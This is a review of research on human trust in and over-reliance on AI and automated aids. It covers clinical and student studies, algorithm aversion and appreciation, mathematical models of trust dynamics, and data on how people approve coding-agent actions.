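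The harm from over-reliance depends heavily on how often the AI errs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted its error in a way that met a strict definition of harm. This one-in-ten rate is far below the rates in the other experiments, but researchers in those experiments planted the errors and may have made them more convincing than those a good system makes on its own.

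### Students who may not notice the influence

People who do not notice how much an AI sways them are unlikely to correct for it. Ren (2026) tested this in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university, who worked on 24 problems in reasoning, reading data and judging claims. Everyone first answered each problem alone, and two of the three groups then consulted ChatGPT, which was right about two-thirds of the time.

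When ChatGPT was wrong, the final answers of students who simply consulted it matched its answer 62.4 percent of the time. This figure includes students who had made the same mistake before they asked, whom some researchers would not count as over-reliant. Among students who had to write down their own reasons before finalising an answer, the figure was 39.7 percent. The students who simply consulted ChatGPT still benefited from it overall, getting 72.4 percent of the problems right, compared with 65.8 percent for students without AI.

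Ren also asked students how much ChatGPT had influenced each answer, and concluded that those who simply consulted it underestimated its influence. The evidence for this is weak because Ren compared the ratings with how often students' answers matched ChatGPT's. A student who already had the same answer, and truthfully said that ChatGPT had not influenced her, would look unaware of its influence. The scores behind the conclusion also average below zero in both groups, which is impossible if they were standardised across the two equal-sized groups together, as the paper describes. The fall from 62.4 to 39.7 percent is a firmer result because it comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups. Ren did not measure trust in ChatGPT on a scale, so the study does not show whether the writing task lowered it.

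### Refusing an algorithm that has made mistakes

The best-known evidence of aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In most of their experiments, participants used real admissions data to forecast how well applicants to a business school would do there. Beforehand, they either practised making forecasts, watched a statistical model make them, did both, or did neither. Those who practised or watched learned how accurate the forecasts had been. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a human's, usually their own.

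In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model made better forecasts than the participants. But people who had seen its forecasts, including its errors, were much less likely to choose it, even if they had also watched it beat their own forecasts and so had evidence that they would not do better themselves. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were in the model and in the human, and found that confidence in the model fell more than confidence in a human who made similar errors. These ratings measured something close to trust, which the researchers changed indirectly by deciding who saw the errors.

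Something similar may have happened in Kenya, where 16 primary care clinics used a system based on a language model to advise clinicians. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians ignored many of its beneficial recommendations. In a parallel study, they said they had lost confidence in the tool when its responses did not fit the case. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but nobody varied how many poor responses clinicians saw, and busy clinicians may ignore good advice for other reasons.

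Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In one experiment, participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and could revise their estimate after seeing advice. Everyone saw the same advice, but those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates further towards it. The same happened when participants forecast the popularity of songs and judged how attracted one person would be to another. The researchers inferred trust from how far participants moved towards the advice.

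### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A common explanation for aversion is that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so they lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema, an idea that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues developed in the early 2000s. If this explanation is right, people should also trust a machine more than a person at the start.

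In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested both predictions with an online simulated medical X-ray task. Each participant had a support agent labelled as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The agent's support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Participants rated how much they trusted the agent and how reliable they thought it was, and the researchers also recorded trust behaviour.

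The human expert came first on both ratings, the AI second and the novice last. Imperfect support reduced trust, but participants were equally forgiving towards all three. Both findings count against the schema, and the study is unusual in varying the label while measuring attitude and behaviour separately. Still, failing to find a difference in forgiveness does not prove there is none. Rieger and colleagues also compared people's reactions to three advisers, whereas participants in most of Dietvorst's experiments chose between a model and themselves. People may be no harsher on machines than on other advisers, but more forgiving of their own mistakes than of anyone else's.

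### What makes people lean one way or the other

Whether people had seen the algorithm err explains most of the conflict between Dietvorst and Logg. Logg's participants received advice without learning how accurate it was. Dietvorst's participants were much more willing to choose the model if they had not watched it work. Marcoccia's participants never saw the correct answers, and hardly any of them held back.

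However, people do not always stop accepting a system's advice after seeing it make errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 10 right and 11 wrong. After each decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct. They still accepted about two-thirds of the recommendations, although fewer than half were right. They accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16 percent of the right ones.

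Participants clearly leaned towards the AI. The true leaning may be slightly stronger, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. However, the first four recommendations were all correct, which gave participants a good early impression. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, they also had to decide on each recommendation separately and could not choose to rely on their own judgement for the whole session. A wrong diagnosis may look plausible even to someone who knows that the system often errs.

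Whether people prefer an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. In Logg's experiments, participants' preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. Rieger's participants trusted the AI more than a novice and less than an expert, so an experimenter could find a preference for either AI or humans by changing the description of the human.

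The type of task probably matters too. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice, than for those that seemed objective, such as financial advice. But Logg's participants followed an algorithm's advice more than other people's even when judging romantic attraction.

Expertise makes people less inclined to follow a machine, which protects them from its errors but can also lead them to reject good advice. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI advice with an explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21 percent, while physicians' accuracy held steady. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, wrong suggestions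 about ear infections did not mislead the most experienced physicians, who still benefited from the support. But the national security professionals in one of Logg's experiments used an algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

Experts may not know which advice to reject. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded what clinicians did when an AI disagreed with their first diagnosis.

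| Clinicians | Disagreements with the AI | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

Professors rejected the AI about twice as often as senior residents, but were no more likely to be right when they did. In all, 71 of the 104 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. The AI may have been wrong in some of these cases too, so these rejections may not all show aversion to the AI. When clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis, they were right 96 percent of the time.

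*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that more experienced clinicians trusted AI less, which is reasonable because they have less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so lower trust alone would make them reject more of both.

### Trust or less work

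Few of these experiments can show that trust caused the errors, because most of them did not measure it.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Whether students had an aid | Inferred from responses |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Access to AI and payment | Not measured, though one study asked about confidence in answers |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | Errors in the AI's recommendations | Inferred from diagnoses |
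| Teng and colleagues | Correct, misleading or no AI explanations | Inferred from answers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Whether each suggestion was right | Inferred from ratings of mammograms |
| Ren | Access to ChatGPT and a writing task | Inferred from answers, with ratings of ChatGPT's influence |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Whether each recommendation was right | Measured for every case |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Whether people saw the model's errors | Measured as confidence in the model |
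| Logg and colleagues | The label on the advice | Inferred from revised estimates |
| Rieger and colleagues | The label and the errors | Measured by ratings and behaviour |

An earlier version of the medical review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together. The review concludes that attitudes such as trust consistently predicted whether clinicians accepted an AI's recommendations. However, "consistently" describes the direction of the link, which could still be as weak as the average correlation of 0.15 that Patton found.

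People can trust wrong advice less than right advice and still follow it. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The link between trust and acceptance may also be weaker than the study suggests. Participants chose to accept or reject before rating their trust on the same screen, so they could adjust the rating to fit the choice. One of the three questions in the trust score also asked how likely they were to act on the recommendation, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude.

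People can make the same errors to save effort, even when they have little trust in the machine. Working out a diagnosis takes longer than reading one, and people have less need to think of an alternative when they are given a fluent recommendation. In Ren's study, students who had to write down their reasons spent about 18 seconds longer on each problem than students who only consulted ChatGPT, and they followed far less of its wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy, which gave them a reason to work harder but did not make the aid less reliable. Payment had a similar effect in Marcoccia's experiments.

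Trust could still play a part, since people who trust an AI less also have more reason to make an effort. But a fall in trust would have different effects under the two explanations. An officer who accepts false matches because she believes the software is nearly perfect should start checking once she learns otherwise. An officer who accepts them because comparing faces is tedious may already doubt the software, and learning about its errors might lower the trust she reports on a questionnaire without changing what she does.

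## How does trust rise, fall and recover with experience?

An officer who accepts every "match" from the machine without checking never finds out which travellers were impostors. Experience corrects her trust only if it includes evidence about the machine, and how much evidence she gets depends partly on how much she already trusts the machine.

### What people bring and what they learn

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the research on automation that followed Lee and See's paper. They traced differences in trust to three sources, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) summarise in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. Dispositional trust is what a person brings to any machine from her personality, culture and beliefs. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular machine. Situational trust depends on present circumstances,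 such as the difficulty of the task, her workload and her mood.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that dispositional trust changes over years or decades, learned trust over hours or days, and situational trust over seconds or minutes. An officer who rates the matcher lower at the end of a hard shift than at the start may just be tired. A researcher who takes one rating before a failure and one after it cannot tell how much of any change comes from what the officer learned and how much from how her day was going.

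### What people can see depends on what they do

Trust affects whether people use a machine, and what they see when they use it affects their trust. This feedback loop can preserve a mistaken opinion. Someone who stops using a machine after a few failures will not notice if its makers later repair it.

How badly the loop between trust and reliance works depends on whether people can judge the machine without relying on it. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) compares radar with the automatic sorter on a photocopier. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they do not accept its information, but people can judge the sorter only by using it.

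An officer who doubts face-matching software compares every face herself and also sees the software's result, so she keeps collecting evidence about its accuracy. An officer who trusts it enough to stop checking collects almost none. When people can check a machine's advice, low trust therefore tends to correct itself, but high trust does not. The pattern tends to reverse when people have to switch the machine on, because users notice its failures, while people who avoid it never see it succeed.

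### Trust with a memory

John Lee and Neville Moray published the first well-known equation for trust over time in 1992. In their simulated pasteurisation plant, each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated trust from 1 to 10 after each one. A pump failed to respond properly on two of the later trials. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model:

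T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t).

T(t) is trust after trial t. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the φ terms determine how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation. Trust after each trial therefore depends partly on trust after the previous trial, and partly on performance and faults in both trials.

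Trust has inertia because part of it carries over from one trial to the next. Suppose φ₁ is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points, with no further direct effect. If everything else stays normal, trust is 1.6 points below its usual level after one more trial, 1.3 points below after two, and about half a point below after six. The effect shrinks by a fifth with each trial, regardless of how many successes or faults came before the fault.

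Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation does not explain why trust should be a sum of these terms, and that it applies only where researchers can measure performance and faults as Lee and Moray did. It also leaves out the feedback loop, since trust in the equation changes in the same way whether or not the operator was using the automatic pump.

Gao and Lee put the loop in. In their model, the operator holds a belief B about how capable the automation is, and the way it changes depends on what she can see:

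B(n) = B(n−1) + k × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)], if she can see how the automation performs,

B(n) = B(n−1) + m × [B₀ − B(n−1)], if she cannot.

C is the automation's true capability, B₀ is what she believed at the beginning, and k and m are fractions. With information, her belief moves towards the truth. Without it, her belief drifts back to where it started. Trust follows belief with a delay:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + ε(n),

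where s sets the speed and ε is random variation. She switches to the automation when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by some margin, and to manual control when her self-confidence exceeds her trust by the same margin.

In this model, when people can judge a machine only by using it, their belief before any experience determines whether they try it again. For example, an operator with self-confidence of 0.70, a margin of 0.05 and an initial belief of 0.60 is working by hand when engineers raise the automation's capability to 0.95. If she can watch it run, her belief rises towards 0.95, and she switches to it once her trust passes 0.75. If she has to use it to judge it, her belief returns to 0.60 and, apart from random variation, she never switches. If her initial belief were 0.80 instead, her belief would drift back to 0.80 and she would try the automation again.

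The drift is an assumption, and a person might equally hold on to her last impression for years. Gao and Lee report that their simulations reproduce the inertia of trust, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the model needs testing against a wider range of data.

### Counting successes and failures

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang proposed a simpler model in 2020. A person keeps two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones, and her expected trust is

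trust = a / (a + b).

Each success adds a weight wₛ to a, and each failure adds a weight w_f to b. The rating she gives varies around this value according to a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, which gives the Beta model its name.

Suppose an officer starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so her trust is 8/10, or 0.80, and that failures have a weight of 3 and successes a weight of 1. One failure raises b to 5, and her trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62. She then needs twelve successes to get back to 20/25, or 0.80. If both had a weight of 1, her trust would fall only to 8/11, or 0.73, and four successes would restore it.

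More experience makes the fall smaller but the recovery no shorter. With a = 80 and b = 20, a failure of weight 3 lowers trust only from 0.80 to 0.78, but she still needs twelve successes to make up for it. In general, the number of successes needed to return to a level of trust t is

(w_f / wₛ) × t / (1 − t).

At a trust level of 0.95 and the same weights, the figure is 57. The more someone trusts a machine, the longer their trust takes to recover fully after a single failure.

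The weights also determine where trust ends up. If a machine is right with probability R, trust settles in the long run at

R × wₛ / [R × wₛ + (1 − R) × w_f].

If successes and failures have equal weight, this equals R, so experience eventually makes trust accurate. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, trust in a machine that is right 95 percent of the time settles at 0.86. An officer with a trust threshold of 0.95 would then accept a machine's output unchecked only if it was right more than 98 percent of the time, and more experience would not correct her low trust.

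According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, the Beta model predicted people's ratings better than Lee and Moray's equation and one later model did. Its obvious weakness is that it assumes the machine's ability stays constant, and it counts a failure from last year as heavily as one from this morning. An officer who starts with no opinion and gives successes and failures equal weights of 1 might see a matcher get 90 percent of 1,000 cases right, then only 50 percent of the next 100. The officer's trust would still be 0.86.

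### Trust after each success and failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much people's trust in an aid changed after each use. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, did a distracting writing task, and then tried to pick the picture they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, which was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

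| Own first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust ratings fell about three times as far after a failure as they rose after a comparable success. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do. The ratings support that conclusion, but they don't show that people weigh failures more heavily than they should. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time has four successes for every failure, so for a person's trust in it to stay level, each failure has to lower that trust four times as far as each success raises it.

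The Beta model leads to the same conclusion. If failures and successes have equal weight, a failure lowers trust in proportion to its current level, t, and a success raises it in proportion to 1 − t. At a trust level of 0.75, a failure therefore lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it. Average trust at the end of the experiment was between 57 and 82, depending on the aid, so the observed ratio gives little reason to think that participants gave failures more weight than successes.

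Trust also depended on the final outcome. When participants were right at first and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same mistake in both cases. This difference is an error if trust is a judgement of how often the aid is right. But theorists who define trust as a willingness to accept risk might expect it to fall more among participants who followed the aid, because they took a risk on it and lost.

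Participants' own performance also affected trust. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led a participant to correct a wrong first answer, but by only 1.2 when her first answer was already right. Wrong advice tended to lower trust less when the participant had also been wrong (4.2 points against 5.0), though this difference could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues treat both patterns as bias, but they could be reasonable. If the participant and the aid both get a picture wrong, the picture was probably hard, so the error is weaker evidence that the aid is bad. An aid is also more useful to a participant when it succeeds where she fails than when it repeats what she already knew.

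Learned trust did not replace dispositional trust, a person's general readiness to trust machines, at least within half an hour. Participants who scored 10 points higher on a questionnaire about this readiness, taken before the experiment, had about 4.5 points more trust at the end of the 40 trials. An aid that was right 10 percentage points more often gained about 13 points of trust.

### People whose trust hardly moves

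Averages can hide how differently people react. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people use a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while drones sent pictures from 100 sites. At each site, an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear". Participants could accept the detector's answer or look away from the circle to search the pictures for a human figure. The detector was right only 62 to 70 percent of the time. After each site, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust in it.

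Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model to each person and sorted people by their average trust and by how well the model predicted their trust. They found the same three groups as earlier studies that used better machines. Bayesian decision makers changed their trust gradually, as the model predicts. Disbelievers had very low trust throughout, and oscillators' trust swung widely.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
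|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Starting trust implied by the average totals | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Average weight of a success | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Average weight of a failure | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Accepted the detector's answer without looking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Average score out of 1,500 | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

People in the largest group gave failures slightly less weight than successes. Only the disbelievers gave failures far more weight, about 15 times as much. The idea that trust builds slowly and collapses quickly may therefore reflect a minority of people, along with the fact that high trust has more room to fall than to rise.

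Trust also moved much less than in the worked example. Bayesian decision makers started with totals adding up to about 360 on average, instead of 10, so a single failure would lower their trust by about 0.3 of a percentage point. This is partly because large totals in the model stand for steady ratings as well as long experience, and the model cannot separate the two. The oscillators have small totals, but their weights are so tiny that the detector's record hardly changes their expected trust. The model therefore treats their swings as random variation, though the swings may well have had a cause it cannot identify.

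The experiment told everyone after each site whether the detector had been right, so disbelievers had evidence of its accuracy. They still looked at the pictures more often, but they were not significantly better at finding threats, and they lost points with the joystick. This looks like aversion to the detector, although the experiment did not assign people to be disbelievers, so those who were may have been worse with a joystick to begin with.

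A low rating was also quite reasonable for the detector's "Danger" warnings. In the version that was right 62 percent of the time, "Danger" was correct in only 8 of 44 cases, while "Clear" was correct in 54 of 56. The Beta model counts all failures together, so it cannot represent someone who learns to ignore "Danger" and rely on "Clear".

Chung and Yang tried to predict people's types from their personalities. Disbelievers tended to expect less of machines and to be more anxious, and a decision tree based on seven characteristics was right 70 percent of the time. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would also be right for 70 percent of the 130 participants, but it would never identify a disbeliever, whereas the tree sometimes did. An agency could not safely use such a test to choose its officers.

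### Machines that get better or worse

A real machine's reliability may change with an update, a new camera or a different mix of travellers. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether trust follows such changes. Online participants judged whether each of 300 pictures was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid whose reliability changed after every 50 pictures. It fell from 100 to 50 percent for 45 people and rose from 50 to 100 for 53. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary, but not how.

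Trust fell, after a delay, in the group whose aid got worse, as one would hope. It also fell in the group whose aid got better, and did not recover even when the aid was perfect. In a second experiment with 49 people, the aid started at 70 percent reliability, and trust rose as the aid improved.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using a system only when it is reasonably reliable. The advice may be sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. After the first 50 pictures, people whose aid's answers had been random trusted it more than people whose aid had been right 70 percent of the time. The first group should have had less trust than the second if the poor start had destroyed it.

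The participants also had very little evidence of how reliable the aid was, because nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right. They could only compare its answers with what they saw. Someone who is right about 70 percent of the pictures by eye agrees with a guessing aid half the time and with a perfect aid 70 percent of the time. Each 10-point improvement in the aid's reliability therefore produces only about two more agreements in 50 pictures, which few people would notice. Trust followed reliability more closely among people who were confident in their own judgement, which fits this explanation, because they had, or thought they had, a way to tell when the aid was right.

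In a follow-up study, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people for an answer before showing them the aid's recommendation, to measure how often they switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Trust stayed flat both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid got worse. Switching tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the two trends differed significantly.

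Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that reliance can change independently of trust, but it may not even show that participants noticed a change. A person who disagrees with a perfect aid is always wrong, and probably found the picture hard. When she disagrees with an aid that guesses, she is often right and may be quite sure of her answer. Someone who always switches to the aid's answer when unsure, and never when sure, would therefore switch more often when the better aid disagrees with her, without having learned anything about it.

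In other experiments, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found that trust tended to rise with systems that were more than 70 percent accurate and fall with less accurate ones. The Beta model has no fixed threshold. With equal weights, trust rises whenever a machine does better than the person expected and falls whenever it does worse, so a turning point near 70 percent could just mean that people began with trust of about 0.7. Border officers who expected near perfection could therefore lose trust in a matcher that was right 95 percent of the time.

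### An unfair machine and an excuse

Machines can also disappoint people by being unfair, which a count of right and wrong answers may not capture. In an online experiment described in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Markus Langer and colleagues had participants evaluate sets of job applicants over twelve rounds. Either a human or an automated system had preselected the applicants. In rounds five to eight, most of the preselected applicants were men, which suggested unfair bias. Before round nine, participants received an excuse for this.

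Participants initially trusted the automated system less than the human. The suspicious selections then reduced trust less for the system than for the human, and the excuse also restored it less. As with the robot in Alarcon and colleagues' trust game, people may not see the machine as capable of betrayal, so its excuse may seem less like remorse.

Another possible explanation is that trust started lower, so it had less far to fall and there was less for an excuse to repair. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a human and a machine that people trust equally at the start. If the selections became balanced again when trust improved after round eight, it is also hard to attribute the improvement to the excuse alone, because a return to good behaviour restores some trust by itself. After a car swerved in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, drivers regained trust in it once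 it drove well again, without any apology.

### Weeks and months of use

People spend years with machines at work, much longer than an hour in a laboratory. In studies that followed people for longer, trust often rose, but not always. The 2025 study *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* asked students about their trust in Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, after a first session and again after longer use.

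| Students whose trust | After first use | After longer use |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Fell | 16.9% | 36.6% |

More than a third of participants lost trust in the assistant as they got to know it better. Some had probably been too impressed by the first session, which would make their loss of trust a correction, but the ratings alone are not enough to confirm this.

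Trust can also rise with experience. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) summarises a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which experts at a logistics company came to trust an AI over time, although they recognised its imperfections. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful from one session to the next, whichever version they talked to. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they considered AI more reliable over time. General surveys of this kind are hard to interpret because AI models improved quickly over the same period. People may have come to trust the same AI more, or they may have noticed that they were using a better one.

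In Bonnie Muir's account, trust grows in stages as a machine proves competent and shrinks when it fails. The more recent *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) disputes that trust explains much of how people use AI. In the study, people kept using conversational AI despite its errors if they felt it enabled them to do more. Lee and See's chain allows for such people, but their continued use is then poor evidence that they trust the AI.

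The largest body of data on growing reliance concerns coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used the company's agent, Claude Code. By default at the time, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. Accepting actions without seeing them first is a trusting action in the strict sense, and a very large number of people did it here in real work.

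Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise reflects "a steady accumulation of trust". It may, but Anthropic did not ask users what they thought of the agent. The figures also compare sessions at different levels of experience, so the share using automatic approval could rise without any user changing their behavior. Suppose 1,000 people start, of whom 200 always use automatic approval and 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share rises from 20 to 40 percent. People who dislike an agent tend to stop using it, so they are missing from the data on experienced users.

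Some evidence suggests that inexperienced people give up sooner. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions. Among those in which something went wrong, 19 percent failed without producing a line of code when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The study did not track whether the novices came back. If many did not, the remaining users would be those who had met fewer failures or knew how to get past them.

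Users who do change their behavior may have reasons other than trust. Approving hundreds of harmless actions is tedious, and users need time to discover the setting that stops the agent from asking for approval. The agent also improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Under the cost rule, staff should have checked a better agent less, so they might have done so even if their trust was perfectly calibrated.

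Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it would mean that their use of automatic approval overstates how much risk they accept. But people who approve each step can refuse a bad action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users could therefore be interrupting more while checking less overall. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

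These results are hard to transfer to a border or a clinic because a programmer can run the code and often finds out within minutes whether it works. Even a programmer who approves everything therefore gets evidence about the agent, whereas a border officer who accepts every "match" gets no such evidence about the matching system.

Requiring people to approve each action does not guarantee that they look at it. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check as the default for most individual users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which Anthropic argues for the change, reports that users had approved 97 percent of the prompts. However, they rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that the agent presented, so the same people could be critical when a decision seemed worth their attention. The approval rate would also be high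 if nearly all the actions were safe.

The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and those who clicked fastest would have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Even so, both trust and tedium would produce such a decline, because people who have seen 50 harmless requests have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless and may be too bored to read it.

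## What happens to reliance when trust is changed on purpose?

Records of people using coding agents don't show whether trust makes them check less. Experimenters can test this more directly by changing trust and counting how often people then accept wrong advice or reject right advice. If trust affects bias, changing trust alone should make one of these errors less common and the other more common. An intervention can reduce both only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

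Mishra and colleagues compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75 percent of cases. With one interface, people followed 67.8 percent of the right advice and rejected 43.8 percent of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4 percent of the right advice but rejected only 35.4 percent of the wrong advice. The interfaces changed how often people followed the AI, but did not help them judge when to follow it. People still made good decisions more often with the second interface (67 percent of the time, against 62 percent with the first) because the AI was usually right, and they would have reached 75 percent by following it every time.

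### Accuracy figures and feedback

The simplest way to change an officer's trust is to tell her how often the matcher is right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust more than the confidence a model displayed in its individual answers.

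A single accuracy figure can correct an officer's general leaning, but because it applies to every case, she can't use it to decide which "match" to doubt. People may also not fully act on the figure, as happened when Bartlett and McCarley told participants how accurate their aid was.

Outcome feedback means telling people after each case what happened, which gives them their own evidence. Ahn and colleagues tested it in two experiments with 800 and 711 people, who predicted whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first made 12 predictions alone, then revised them after seeing the predictions of an AI that was right about 79 percent of the time. Only some participants learned the true outcome after each revision.

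Feedback made participants move further towards the AI's prediction, raising the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Their errors shrank much less, by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the change could be due to chance.

Ahn and colleagues trace the difference to extreme reactions. With feedback, participants moved past the AI's prediction in 21 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent without it, and moved away from the prediction in 7 percent, compared with 3. They call the first reaction overtrust, but someone who starts at 50 percent, sees a prediction of 70 and ends at 90 may instead have learned something about the scoring. The main measure was absolute error, which favors extreme predictions. If a couple has a 70 percent chance of a second date, predicting 70 percent gives an average error of 0.42,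 while predicting 100 percent gives 0.30. Participants' errors kept shrinking as they overshot the AI's prediction, until they had moved about twice the distance from their first estimate to that prediction.

When participants who received feedback did worse because they had followed the AI, they gave its next prediction less weight and made larger errors, even though the AI was better than they were on average. This is some of the most direct support for the claim by Lai and colleagues that declining trust can increase bias. However, it comes from an exploratory analysis, and Ahn and colleagues inferred trust from behaviour.

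The weight of advice, by design, does not measure whether the advice was right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, looked at right and wrong advice separately. Their participants solved reasoning puzzles and could usually consult an AI, which was right on some puzzles and wrong on others. One group learned after each puzzle whether their answer was correct and earned 20 cents for each correct one.

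| Correct answers | No feedback or payment | Feedback and payment |
|---|---|---|
| AI available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| No AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

This intervention improved decisions without increasing one error to reduce the other. But accuracy rose most on the puzzle that participants had to solve without AI, where trust in the AI could not affect their answers. The most likely explanation is that participants thought harder. Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with payment, so their experiment cannot show which of the two caused the improvement.

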